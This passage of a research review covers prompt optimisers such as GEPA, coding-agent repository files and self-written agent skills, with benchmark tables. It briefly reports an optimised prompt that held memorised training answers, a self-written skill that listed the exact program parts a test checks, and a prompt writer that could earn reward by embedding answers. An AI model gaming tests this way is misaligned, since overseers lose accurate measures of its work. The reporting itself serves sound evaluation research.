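| Claude Haiku 4.5, optimised prompt | 74.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original prompt | 90.0% | 20.5% |

The optimised prompt halved Haiku's false alarms, but Haiku also missed about twice as many bad references. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, caught far more bad references and raised false alarms at about the same rate as Haiku with the optimised prompt.

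A simple change of wording can have an effect of similar size. In a separate test on 150 references, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a shortened version of the original prompt. Its false alarm rate fell from 58.0% to 21.2%, and the share of bad references it caught fell from 91.4% to 72.0%, so its balanced accuracy rose from about 67% to 75%. The same shortened prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's balanced accuracy from about 89% to 84%. Trying a few versions by hand and measuring the results for each model might therefore have achieved much of what GEPA did.

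*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tests more directly whether a person could write down what an optimiser finds. The researchers used an optimiser to improve the prompt of an agent that researches questions and writes reports, then wrote a short recipe of the general rules in the new prompt. On 100 held-out tasks, the optimised prompt raised the agent's score by 0.083 and the recipe raised it by 0.047, or 57% as much. The 0.036 difference between the two was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.096).

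The people who wrote the recipe had already seen the optimiser's rules, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of those rules unaided. It does suggest that much of the benefit comes from a few rules that a person can understand and maintain. The optimised prompt also contained answers memorised from its training examples, and these answers seem to have been useless on new topics.

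### Rewriting the prompt or adding examples

Besides using labelled examples to improve the instructions, a developer can paste some into the prompt or have a program retrieve the most similar ones for each new question.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared these options using GPT-4o-mini on 200 test questions from each of six datasets. Each method could use the same number of labelled examples, either 100, 200 or 300. In the rewriting method, GPT-4o-mini revised its own prompt for up to three rounds, using questions it had got wrong.

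| Method | Average accuracy, best of the three sizes |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no examples | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt | 74.3% |
| Fixed examples in the prompt | 77.8% |
| Five similar examples retrieved for each question | 78.3% |

On average, rewriting did no better than leaving the prompt alone. It did score highest on one dataset, a set of questions about social situations, with 79.0% against 77.5% for the basic prompt.

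Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best results on each dataset. The largest gap between rewriting and retrieval was on elementary maths questions, where retrieval reached 66.0% and rewriting 53.0% with 300 examples each. They did not test that gap for significance, but with 200 questions, a 13-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

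The experiment's rules may have hurt rewriting on maths in particular. The prompt required GPT-4o-mini to output only the letter or text of its chosen option, and revisions had to keep that format. So a revision could not usefully tell the model to write out its working, the kind of instruction that had helped most on maths problems in earlier studies. A stronger writer model or a longer search might also have done better.

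Still, a company with 300 checked sales workbooks should compare a rewritten prompt with one that includes a few retrieved workbooks as examples. If retrieval works as well, the company can add new workbooks as they arrive without rerunning the optimiser.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Older models sometimes needed to be told to do things that newer ones do anyway, such as thinking through a problem before answering. If prompt optimisers mostly add instructions of this kind, they should help stronger models less.

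Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, found that prompt optimisation helped larger models less. They tested three optimisers on two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using two classification tasks and two writing tasks. The average relative improvements were 0.9% and 1.0% for DeepSeek, and 1.2% and 2.0% for Gemini. They then ran one optimiser on smaller models. On a task of rating how positive a film review is, the improvement was 12% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 5.9% for one with 72 billion, and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion.

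For DeepSeek, that 1.1% was a rise in accuracy from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more reviews out of 500. The gain was small partly because the optimiser mostly replaced words with synonyms or asked for brevity. For a news-sorting task, it changed "text" to "news article". Zhou, Wu and colleagues think this helped the small models but gave the large ones no new information.

The starting prompts were very basic (one was "Please summarize the main context"), so earlier tuning by an expert doesn't explain why the large models had little room to improve. But the tasks were also simple, with few hidden requirements for an optimiser to discover. DeepSeek differs from the Qwen models in much more than size, and the study included no reasoning models.

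Newer results fill that gap but disagree with each other. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), from November, tested four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models and found no gains on any of five outside benchmarks. In three of five runs without a safeguard, optimisation made the prompt much worse, and a developer who hadn't compared it with the original would have deployed it. One reason for the lack of gains is that some tasks depend on facts the model doesn't have, and better wording can't supply them.

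Giummarra and colleagues, however, found held-out gains of more than five points on maths problems with two recent open models. The deep-research optimiser also improved held-out results in every run. Weak models do not always gain much. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), GEPA raised average accuracy for six of eight models, but the weakest stayed far behind.

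The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as model size. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts separately for five models from 2024 on eight tasks, including several from the software company SAP. Optimisation helped most on complex or open-ended tasks, such as advising customers about products. It did little where models already did well, and sometimes lowered their scores.

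Optimising the prompts also changed which model ranked first. On a set of school maths problems, an open model with only 8 billion parameters overtook much larger ones to take first place. Across the eight tasks, the average rank correlation between the models' order before and after optimisation was only 0.23, where 1 would mean no change. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation once, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance.

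The results may be mixed because stronger models need less general advice but still can't guess a user's private conventions. For example, a model won't know that a company counts returned goods in the month of sale unless the prompt or the workbook includes this rule. An optimiser can infer the rule from examples with correct totals, and the sales manager can state it directly.

### When to expect a model to win

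A model is most likely to write a better prompt than a human when examples reveal requirements that nobody has written down properly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares GEPA's prompts with manual starter prompts for evaluators, which are models that judge a support agent's work. On every task, the evaluators agreed with human specialists more often when they used GEPA's prompts. The improvement was small on two tasks. On another, the manual instructions seem to have conflicted with how the specialists judged cases, and GEPA's prompt reached 89% accuracy.

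People can misdescribe their own standards, and an optimiser that works from their decisions can correct the description. The optimiser's advantage comes from the record of those decisions, so it should shrink if the person writing the prompt studies the same record.

The quality of the starting prompt matters for a similar reason. A model can easily improve a one-line instruction, but Smartling's experts had already covered much of what GEPA would later learn from labelled examples. The next step is to start the optimiser from the expert's prompt and have it look for remaining failures. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues recommend trying this for error checking, where the expert's prompt and GEPA's were each better at different parts of the task, but they did not test it.

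Without a reliable way to score prompts, there is little reason to expect a model to write better ones than a person. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which people got unreliable results when they refined prompts for labelling data without correct labels to check against. An automatic optimiser also gave unreliable results when correct labels were scarce.

Automated scores can also miss problems that a person would notice. People testing Anthropic's research agents noticed that the agents kept choosing low-quality websites written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. The automated tests had not caught this, so they would have given an optimiser no signal to fix it. Anthropic's team added advice about source quality to the prompts, which helped.

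## Do instructions that agents write for their own later use help them?

A prompt optimiser can test each version of a prompt on the task the prompt is for, but an agent that writes instructions for later work usually can't test them this way, because nobody has set the later tasks yet.

These instructions mostly take two forms. One is a repository file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads to learn how a software project's folders are organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. Developers write some of these files by hand, and most coding agents have a command that generates one. The other is a skill, which records a procedure, such as building a pivot table, that may be useful in many projects.

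The agent's software puts a repository file into the prompt in every session, so the file's tokens take up context whether or not the task needs them. A skill adds only its name and description until the agent opens it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that the median instruction file was roughly 1,200 tokens long.

However, an agent that chooses which skills to open may miss one it needs. *SkillsBench* pairs tasks with suitable skills that people have written. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that Claude completed 55.4% of these tasks when told to load all the skills provided, and 51.2% when it chose which ones to load.

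### Repository files

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of programming tasks. The first set had 300 tasks from popular projects without a repository file, and the second had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted the tasks with no file and with a file it had generated using its maker's recommended command. On the second set, it also attempted them with the developers' files. The table gives the success rates on the second set.

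| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Across both sets, the model-written files lowered success in five of eight comparisons, in one case by only 0.1 points. The average drop was about half a point on the popular projects and two points on the others, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and 0.37). The developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21).

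Agents scored about four points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, a significant difference (p = 0.038). But each agent attempted each task only once per setting, and the difference would not be significant after a strict correction for the researchers' four comparisons. This is modest evidence that developers write better files than agents do.

The files had a much clearer effect on cost. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and added about two and a half to four steps. The developers' files raised the cost by up to 19% and added about three steps.

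Most of the extra cost came from agents following the instructions in the files, which led them to run more tests and to search and read more files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. GPT-5.2 also wrote 14–22% more reasoning with a model-written file. When the researchers cut the section on testing from these files, GPT-5.2's average cost on the lesser-known projects fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

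Three of the four models nearly always included an overview of the project, but this didn't help agents find the right code. They took about as many steps as before to reach a file that needed changing, except for GPT-5.1 Mini, which took significantly more. This was partly because it searched for the repository file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt.

A further experiment suggests why model-written files helped so little. After generating the files, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects and ran three of the agents again. The model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The agents had probably been summarising documentation that agents could read directly in later sessions, so the summaries helped only when that documentation was gone.

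*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), however, found that repository files cut both an agent's average output and its average time per task by about 20%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests how both results could be right. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With this file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell by about a quarter. A file could therefore save work by warning about slow tests, even if instructions to run tests add work. But that comparison covered only five tasks, and the same agent was slower with another project's file.

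Khatri found no effect on success for either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed a 30-point difference almost half the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The failures are more informative. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. A description of the project would not have corrected this design error.

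### Skills written before trying the task

*SkillsBench* contains 87 tasks in eight fields. Li and colleagues required the human-written skills to teach how to solve a type of problem without giving away the answer, and rejected submissions whose skills contained task-specific file names, numbers or commands. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

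In one task, agents had to build Excel pivot tables from population and income data. Without a skill, they loaded the data correctly but almost never produced a working pivot table, and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With a skill that gave the steps for a particular Python library, they succeeded in 40.7%.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than most users would see. The researchers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by their own quality score. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

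Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, each agent read the task and explored the working environment, but was told to write a skill and not solve the task. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
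| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. To find out why, the researchers read the records of some runs with large differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 such runs, Codex or Gemini CLI never opened or mentioned the new skill. This would explain a lack of improvement, but an unopened skill shouldn't make an agent 11 points worse. A few runs were missing, but too few to explain the drop, so something else about the set-up may have lowered the scores.

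Claude Code had a different problem because it wrote the skill and attempted the task in the same run. On one task, converting a 3D model to another format, it produced a correct file during the session for writing the skill. It had been told not to solve the task in that session, so it saved the file in a temporary folder. The run ended before the session for solving the task had produced anything.

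Agents that did open their skills tended to trust them. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent had confidently written in its skill that the scan's units were millimetres, and had included a script to convert them. In both solving sessions, the agent ran the script without question and got an answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, so the mistake was understandable. The best result for a self-written skill was also misleading, because the agent had listed the exact parts of the program that the test would check.

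These problems make the 8- to 11-point losses a poor measure of how good the advice was. But getting agents to open their skills doesn't seem to be enough. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of investment tasks, agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model. The skills made agents use more turns and tokens but rarely improved accuracy.

### Are short skills better?

Li and colleagues found that shorter human-written skills were associated with larger gains. Success rose by 19.0 and 21.5 points in the two groups of tasks with shorter skills, by 14.5 points in a group with longer skills, and by only 0.7 points on tasks with the most exhaustive skills. Success also rose more on tasks with fewer skills, by 18 or 19 points with one to three skills and by 10.1 points with four or more.

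These numbers are weaker evidence against exhaustive skills than they appear. The longest group contained only five tasks, and the researchers compared different tasks instead of giving agents a short and a long version of the same skill. Hard tasks may need more explanation. Still, the skills that lowered success are also evidence against exhaustive ones. Some led agents to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or to use software that the agents couldn't debug. At about 2 kilobytes, the product-self-knowledge skill is less than half the median length, so it should at least avoid the problems caused by excess text.

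### Generated skills that beat handcrafted ones

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, got a very different result with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks and 22 skills. Each skill has a handcrafted version, adapted from public sources, and a version drafted by a leading model. The researchers put one version directly into the prompt and called the model once, without tools or retries.

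Averaged over 13 models, the share of attempts that passed every test was 34.1% with no skill, 34.1% with the handcrafted skills and 36.8% with the generated ones. The generated skills beat the handcrafted ones for 12 of the 13 models. But the benefit was small. With partial credit for the share of tests passed, the generated skills raised the average score by less than one point.

The handcrafted skills were often too narrow. For example, the handcrafted SQL skill only covers turning an unfamiliar database into a structured text file, while the generated one is a seven-section reference on writing and speeding up many kinds of database queries. Since each skill has to serve many tasks, the broader one is more likely to contain something relevant. In *SkillsBench*, by contrast, people paired each task with skills that suited it, so short, specific skills had an advantage.

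Models in AFTER also don't have to find the skill, because its text is always in the prompt. And AFTER doesn't really test whether a model can write for itself, because all 13 models got the same generated skills, and many of them were small models getting advice from a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, which could also favour the kind of advice that models write.

### Skills written after experience

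The self-written skills in *SkillsBench* came from agents that had not yet tried the task. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience would help. It has 30 families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure. The agent first attempts three of the tasks in a family. After an attempt, a separate model call reads a summary of what the agent did, along with the test results, and may write or revise a skill.

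The researchers then freeze the skills and test the agent on the other three tasks, which are harder. One places the procedure inside a broader request, one includes a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together. The table shows how each kind of skill changed success on these held-out tasks, averaged over ten models.

| How the skill was made | Change from no skill (points) |
|---|---|
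| Written by a model before any attempt, never revised | −2.56 |
| Written by a model after the first attempt, revised after failures | −2.56 |
| Written by a model after the first attempt, revised after every attempt | +0.44 |
| Human-edited starting skill, never revised | −2.44 |
| Human-edited starting skill, revised after failures | −0.67 |
| Human-edited starting skill, revised after every attempt | +0.78 |

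These effects are all small. Each model attempted 90 held-out tasks, so a gain of 0.44 points is four more successes in 900 attempts, and a loss of 2.56 points is 23 fewer. Revising after every attempt seems to have done more to avoid harm than to improve performance.

Skills often worked better on the tasks they came from than on held-out tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its three practice tasks in each family with skills revised after failures, it succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% without a skill. On the held-out tasks, the same skills lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%. The skills presumably recorded fixes for particular tasks instead of the procedure the tasks shared.

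Giving the agent the summaries of its earlier attempts worked better than any of these skills, with average success on the held-out tasks of 37.6%, compared with 34.7% with no skill. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning an attempt into a skill loses details that later matter. They also tried making the writer add a script, template or reference file with every revision, which produced larger collections of files but didn't improve average success.

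### Why the results disagree

The table shows how much instructions written by different authors changed the success rate on average, in percentage points, compared with no instructions.

| Study | Human-written | Model-written, before any attempt | Model-written, after attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues (repository files) | +2.4 | −0.5 and −2 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues (*SkillsBench*) | +16.6 | −8.1 to −11.5 | not tested |
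| Belikova and colleagues (AFTER) | about 0 | +2.7 | not tested from scratch |
| Lei and colleagues (*SkillEvolBench*) | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 or +0.4 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the human-written instructions. *SkillsBench* used good skills and chose tasks because skills help with them. AFTER's handcrafted skills were narrow and had no effect on average. In *SkillEvolBench*, a model drafted the starting skills and people edited them, deliberately leaving gaps for the agent to fill. A model's own skills can therefore match the "human" ones in one benchmark and fall far behind them in another, even if the model writes equally well in both.

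*SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that even some of the *SkillsBench* skills explained things agents could already do. For a travel-planning task, they mainly described how to use scripts that a capable agent could understand by reading the code. The researchers rewrote such skills to address the difficult parts of the task. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that on the resulting benchmark, agents did better with skills they had created than with none, and best with the human-written ones.

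Writing instructions after experience is not enough by itself to make them helpful. *SkillEvolBench* makes the most direct comparison, and its skills written before any attempt did exactly as badly as those written after an attempt and revised after failures. AFTER's generated skills helped a little, even though they were written without any traces to learn from.

Experience seems to help more when revised skills are tested before they are kept. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna improve skills for 83 *SkillsBench* tasks and then attempt those tasks. The model read the traces, proposed changes and ran the new versions, and a separate reviewer rejected versions that made no real change or that the agent never opened. With these skills, the model succeeded in 60.7% of attempts, compared with 56.4% with the human-written ones. In *SkillEvolBench*, revisions were added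 to the collection without being tested. But Tao and colleagues aimed each skill at one benchmark task, which is easier than preparing for the altered tasks in *SkillEvolBench*.

The amount and variety of experience matter too. Belikova and colleagues compared skills revised using one training task with skills revised using five. When Codex made the revisions, the score on held-out tasks rose by 0.4 points with one task and 8.3 with five. With the Hermes system, it fell by 1.4 points with one task and rose by 18.0 with five. Three other systems gained at most two points from the five tasks, or lost points, so variety doesn't guarantee a better skill. Revision can also make a skill too specific to one kind of user. Revising the PDF skill on project managers' tasks improved results on those tasks but worsened them on data scientists' tasks, and revising it on data scientists' tasks had the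 opposite effect.

Frequent revision may work for a related reason. A writer that sees only failures tends to add a rule for each one. If it also sees successes, it can learn which steps to keep. In *SkillEvolBench*, revising after every attempt did better than revising only after failures, both for skills the model had started and for those people had edited. The differences were only 3.0 and 1.4 points. More frequent revision also gives the writer more traces, so the study can't tell whether the gain came from seeing successes or from having more traces.

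The model's existing knowledge probably explains most of the rest. Human-written skills in *SkillsBench* raised success by 28.8 points in natural science but by only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen far more training text. A model that writes a skill before trying a task can use only its training and the files available to it. A new session of the same model has both, so the skill might save some time but adds no knowledge. This would also explain why a generated repository file became useful once the other documentation was removed, and why a stronger model's notes can help a weaker one.

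Token savings are just as uneven. Belikova and colleagues measured how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4.6 used on three tasks, with no skill and with one it had developed itself. The skill cut token use by 55% on one task and 26% on another but raised it by 75% on the third. They averaged only four runs per task.

An agent that has just totalled a month of sales will probably help the next session most by writing down facts that session couldn't work out, such as the company's rule on returned goods. A general guide to reading Excel files would probably only add cost. Agents tend to follow their own notes even when the notes are wrong, so someone should test the notes on another month's workbook before relying on them, and keep the record of the original job.

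## Is a model the best author of prompts for itself?

If a model has useful knowledge of itself, it should write better instructions for itself than an equally able model would write for it. For example, a model that knew it tends to skip hidden sheets in a spreadsheet could warn itself about them, while another writer would have to learn this from the model's failed attempts.

Testing whether a model writes the best prompts for itself requires every model to write prompts for every model, including itself. If A's and B's prompts were compared only on A, a difference might only mean that one model is a better prompt writer in general. Suppose A's prompts raise A's score by 6 points and B's by 5, while B's prompts raise A's score by 3 points and B's by 4. The models gain an average of (6 + 4)/2 = 5 points from their own prompts and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points from each other's, so writing for oneself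 adds one point.

The subtraction works if each gain is roughly a sum:

gain(W, T) = average + quality of writer W + responsiveness of task model T + s (only if W = T)

In a square grid, each model makes up the same share of the writers in both groups, and likewise of the task models. The middle terms therefore cancel, leaving s, the same-model advantage.

In the example, B should still use A's prompts, which give it 5 points instead of 4. A same-model advantage makes a model its own best author only if it outweighs any difference in writing ability. Such an advantage also wouldn't prove introspection, since a model might follow wording like its own more readily. The tests of privileged access had the same problem with similar models.

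### Five writers and six task models

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports the largest grid of this kind. A task model attempted half of the tasks in a domain. A writer model read the traces one at a time, noted reasons for the successes and failures, and merged its notes into a skill. The task model then attempted the other half with the skill in its system prompt.

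The five domains were spreadsheets, software repair, web search, tool use and household tasks in a simulated home. Six models served as task models, and five of them also served as writers. The sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, could not reliably follow the writing procedure.

The skills improved results in 75% of the 150 pairings and made them worse in 25%. Results got worse most often on household tasks, in 47% of pairings, compared with 13% on spreadsheets and 13% on software repair.

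Models that performed well did not always write good skills. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest score without a skill (37.2%), but the skills it wrote helped the least, raising scores by an average of 1.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 25.0% without a skill, but the skills it wrote raised scores by 5.9 points.

Huang and colleagues do not compare self-pairings with other pairings, so the table below is a new calculation from their published results. It shows average gains across the five domains, in percentage points, for the five models that played both roles.

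| Model | Gain with its own skills | Gain with other models' skills | Gain its skills gave other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 2.45 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

Models gained 2.45 points on average in the 25 self-pairings and 2.59 in the 100 pairings with another writer. Treating the five domains as independent observations gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −1.1 to +0.8 points for the difference (self minus other), so a large same-model advantage is unlikely, but a small one is possible. A model was its own best writer in five of 25 cases, as expected from choosing among five writers at random. Skills made a model worse in 20% of cases when it wrote them itself and in 21% when another model did.

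GPT-5.4-mini looks like an exception because it gained 1.7 points more from its own skills than from other models'. But its skills also helped other models more than average, so part of that difference comes from its skills being better in general.

All five writers in this grid read the task model's own traces and could learn about its weaknesses from them, so self-knowledge could help only by adding something the traces left out. The writers also had to summarise evidence, and no step called for introspection. Without traces, a model might still have an advantage over an outsider in writing its own prompts, but someone who has traces has little reason to prefer the task model as the writer.

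The traces don't have to come from the task model. Huang and colleagues gave all six task models a spreadsheet skill that GPT-5.4-mini had written from GPT-5.4's traces. This skill raised Qwen3.5-35B's score by 9.5 points, while one that GPT-5.4-mini had written from Qwen's own traces raised it by 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 1.8 points with the skill based on GPT-5.4's traces and fell by 2.7 with the one based on its own. A stronger model's successful traces may show a better method that the weaker model never tried.

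A model also could not reliably recognise good instructions by reading them. When GPT-5.4 judged which of two skills would work better, it was right for 46.4% of 151 pairs, and for only 15.8% of the pairs whose measured performance differed by at least five points. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% with a checklist favouring skills that explain how failures happen, give specific actions and name risky actions to avoid. The researchers had derived the checklist from pairs in the same experiment, which probably inflates that figure. But adding the checklist to the writers' instructions improved the skills in all nine combinations tested, by an average of 1.55 points.

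### Writing from introspection

In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked models to describe themselves without the traces, and measured preferences rather than success at tasks. Ten models answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. Each model then wrote a description of itself, which the researchers used as the system prompt for a fresh copy of the same model.

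The score measures how closely the copy's choices matched the original's, with 1 meaning identical choice probabilities on every question. Two runs of the same model with an ordinary prompt scored 0.979. With the model's own description, the score fell to 0.918. A passage about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954, so the self-descriptions changed the models' behaviour more than irrelevant text did. The descriptions also contained instructions and statements about what the model would refuse, which may explain some of the change.

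In another comparison, models described themselves about as well as another model did when both writers had the same information. For three of the models, a description written from a list of 90 of the model's choices scored 0.781 with that model when it wrote the description itself, and 0.771 when another model wrote it from the same list and instructions. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.040). Self-descriptions written from introspection scored 0.904, but they drew on different information from the other model's descriptions, so the higher score does not by itself show privileged access.

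Many of the 90 choices were unstable, since models often changed their answer when the options were reordered. With more stable questions, the scores rose to 0.852 for the model and 0.846 for the outsider. But Babu and colleagues did not tell the model that the choices were its own, so it had no reason to add any information it had about itself. A model that is given the record and told that the choices are its own might do better.

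Models can write effective descriptions of themselves when they are given something specific to describe. The researchers gave models written policies, such as one favouring caution and human oversight, and asked them to describe themselves while following the policy. When other models were given these descriptions, their choices became more similar to those of the model that wrote the description. The gain was 0.185, compared with 0.198 when they were given the policy itself. Descriptions of the models' ordinary preferences produced no average gain. The models describing a policy had the relevant facts in their prompts, much as Claude does when it recites product details.

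### Reported advantages for the same model

*CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports an advantage for a model's own skills. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each developed skills for 85 *SkillsBench* tasks through repeated attempts. GPT-5.2 then passed 69.8% of the tasks with its own skills, 65.0% with Claude's and 29.6% with none.

The 4.8-point difference is about four tasks, and the paper doesn't report how Claude did with GPT-5.2's skills. If Claude also did better with them, the difference would be because GPT-5.2 is the better writer. Each model had also developed its skills by trying them out itself, so the skills differed in whose failures they had corrected as well as in who wrote them.

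*SkillRevise* (2026) helps separate these two explanations because GPT-5.5 was the default writer throughout. GPT-5.5 revised one set of skills using its own attempts and another using the task model's attempts. The table shows how many of 57 tasks each model completed. GPT-5.5 had succeeded at all 57 with the skills revised from its own attempts.

| Task model | No skill | Skills revised on GPT-5.5's attempts | Skills revised on the task model's attempts |
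|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

Tailoring a skill to the task model led to success on eight to 15 more tasks, although the task model had not written the skill. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a tailored skill counted as successful if any of up to four versions passed the same task that had guided the revisions, while the transferred skill had only one fixed version. Even so, this kind of tailoring could easily explain the advantage in *CoEvoSkills*.

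A model from the same family may also have an advantage as the writer. In *SkillCommit* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B gained an average of 26.3 points on four tasks with skills from the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 20.8 points with skills from GPT-5.4. Related models may write in a way that suits each other. But the comparison included only one task model, so the larger Qwen could equally have written better skills for these four tasks, whichever model used them.

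Elsewhere, prompts by outside writers worked better, sometimes by a wide margin. *Trace2Tower* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at 88.1% of 134 tasks with skills written by GPT-5.4 and 65.7% with skills it had written itself. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at 34 tasks only with GPT-5.4's skills and at four only with its own.

*GRASP* (2026) reports less clear results on a medical benchmark. Across three of the methods it covers, Gemini and gpt-oss scored higher with GPT-5.4's notes than with their own in nine of 12 comparisons. In one of the other three comparisons, gpt-oss scored 49.1% with its own notes and 39.6% with GPT-5.4's. Results often varied widely between the three runs of each method.

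*SkillCraft* (2026) tests four models with skills written by each of the four, but only on eight tasks. Its skills are small programs that combine several tool calls, so a good one saves tokens. Claude's skills succeeded on every task for all four models and cut each model's token use by between 54% and 81%. MiniMax's skills cut token use by at most 18% and sometimes increased it, by as much as 48%. MiniMax therefore saved at least three times as much with Claude's skills as with its own.

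The paper also reports that, with skills written by Gemini, Claude achieved a 69.2% saving and Gemini a 14.8% saving. Only the model doing the task differed, so the comparison shows that Claude made better use of the skills, but it doesn't show that either model was a better author.

### Training a model to write for another

A writer can also learn what works for a particular task model through practice. The team behind PrefPO tried this in a later study. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. The training loop was as follows:

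1. Run gpt-oss-20b with a plain prompt and record each question, the response and whether it was correct.
2. Show the writer ten of these traces and have it write eight alternative prompts.
3. Run gpt-oss-20b on the same ten questions with each prompt. The writer's reward is the share of correct answers, or −0.1 if the prompt has the wrong format.
4. Adjust the writer's weights so that prompts like the higher-scoring ones become more likely, then repeat with new traces.

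The researchers trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks, using 12,800 prompts for each. A writer could in principle earn rewards by putting answers to the ten questions in its prompt, but the final scores come from separate questions. Each writer in the table below wrote ten prompts, and the table shows gpt-oss-20b's average accuracy with them.

| Writer | Enigmata (puzzles) | BBEH (multi-step reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) |
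|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The trained writer beat both much larger models on the first two benchmarks. On PlanBench it was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but well behind Claude Opus 5. On JustLogic, a set of logic problems that none of the writers had trained on, the three trained writers' prompts led to accuracies of 53.0% to 54.4%. Prompts from Claude Opus 5 led to 55.4% and those from GPT-5.6 Sol to 59.6%, while a prompt that GEPA found by searching on this benchmark led to 65.5%.

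gpt-oss-20b wrote none of the prompts, so these results measure skill at writing prompts, not self-knowledge. But they show that a small model can learn a good deal about how to prompt another specific model.

Some of what the writer learned seems specific to that model's family. When the Enigmata writer read other models' traces and wrote prompts for them, gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points, but GPT-5 nano gained only 1.2 and three other models lost 1.7 to 3.4. One of the BBEH writer's prompts bans phrases such as "I guess" and "it's too complex" and requires the model to work through every step. This may have corrected a tendency to give up early, which some other models might not share.

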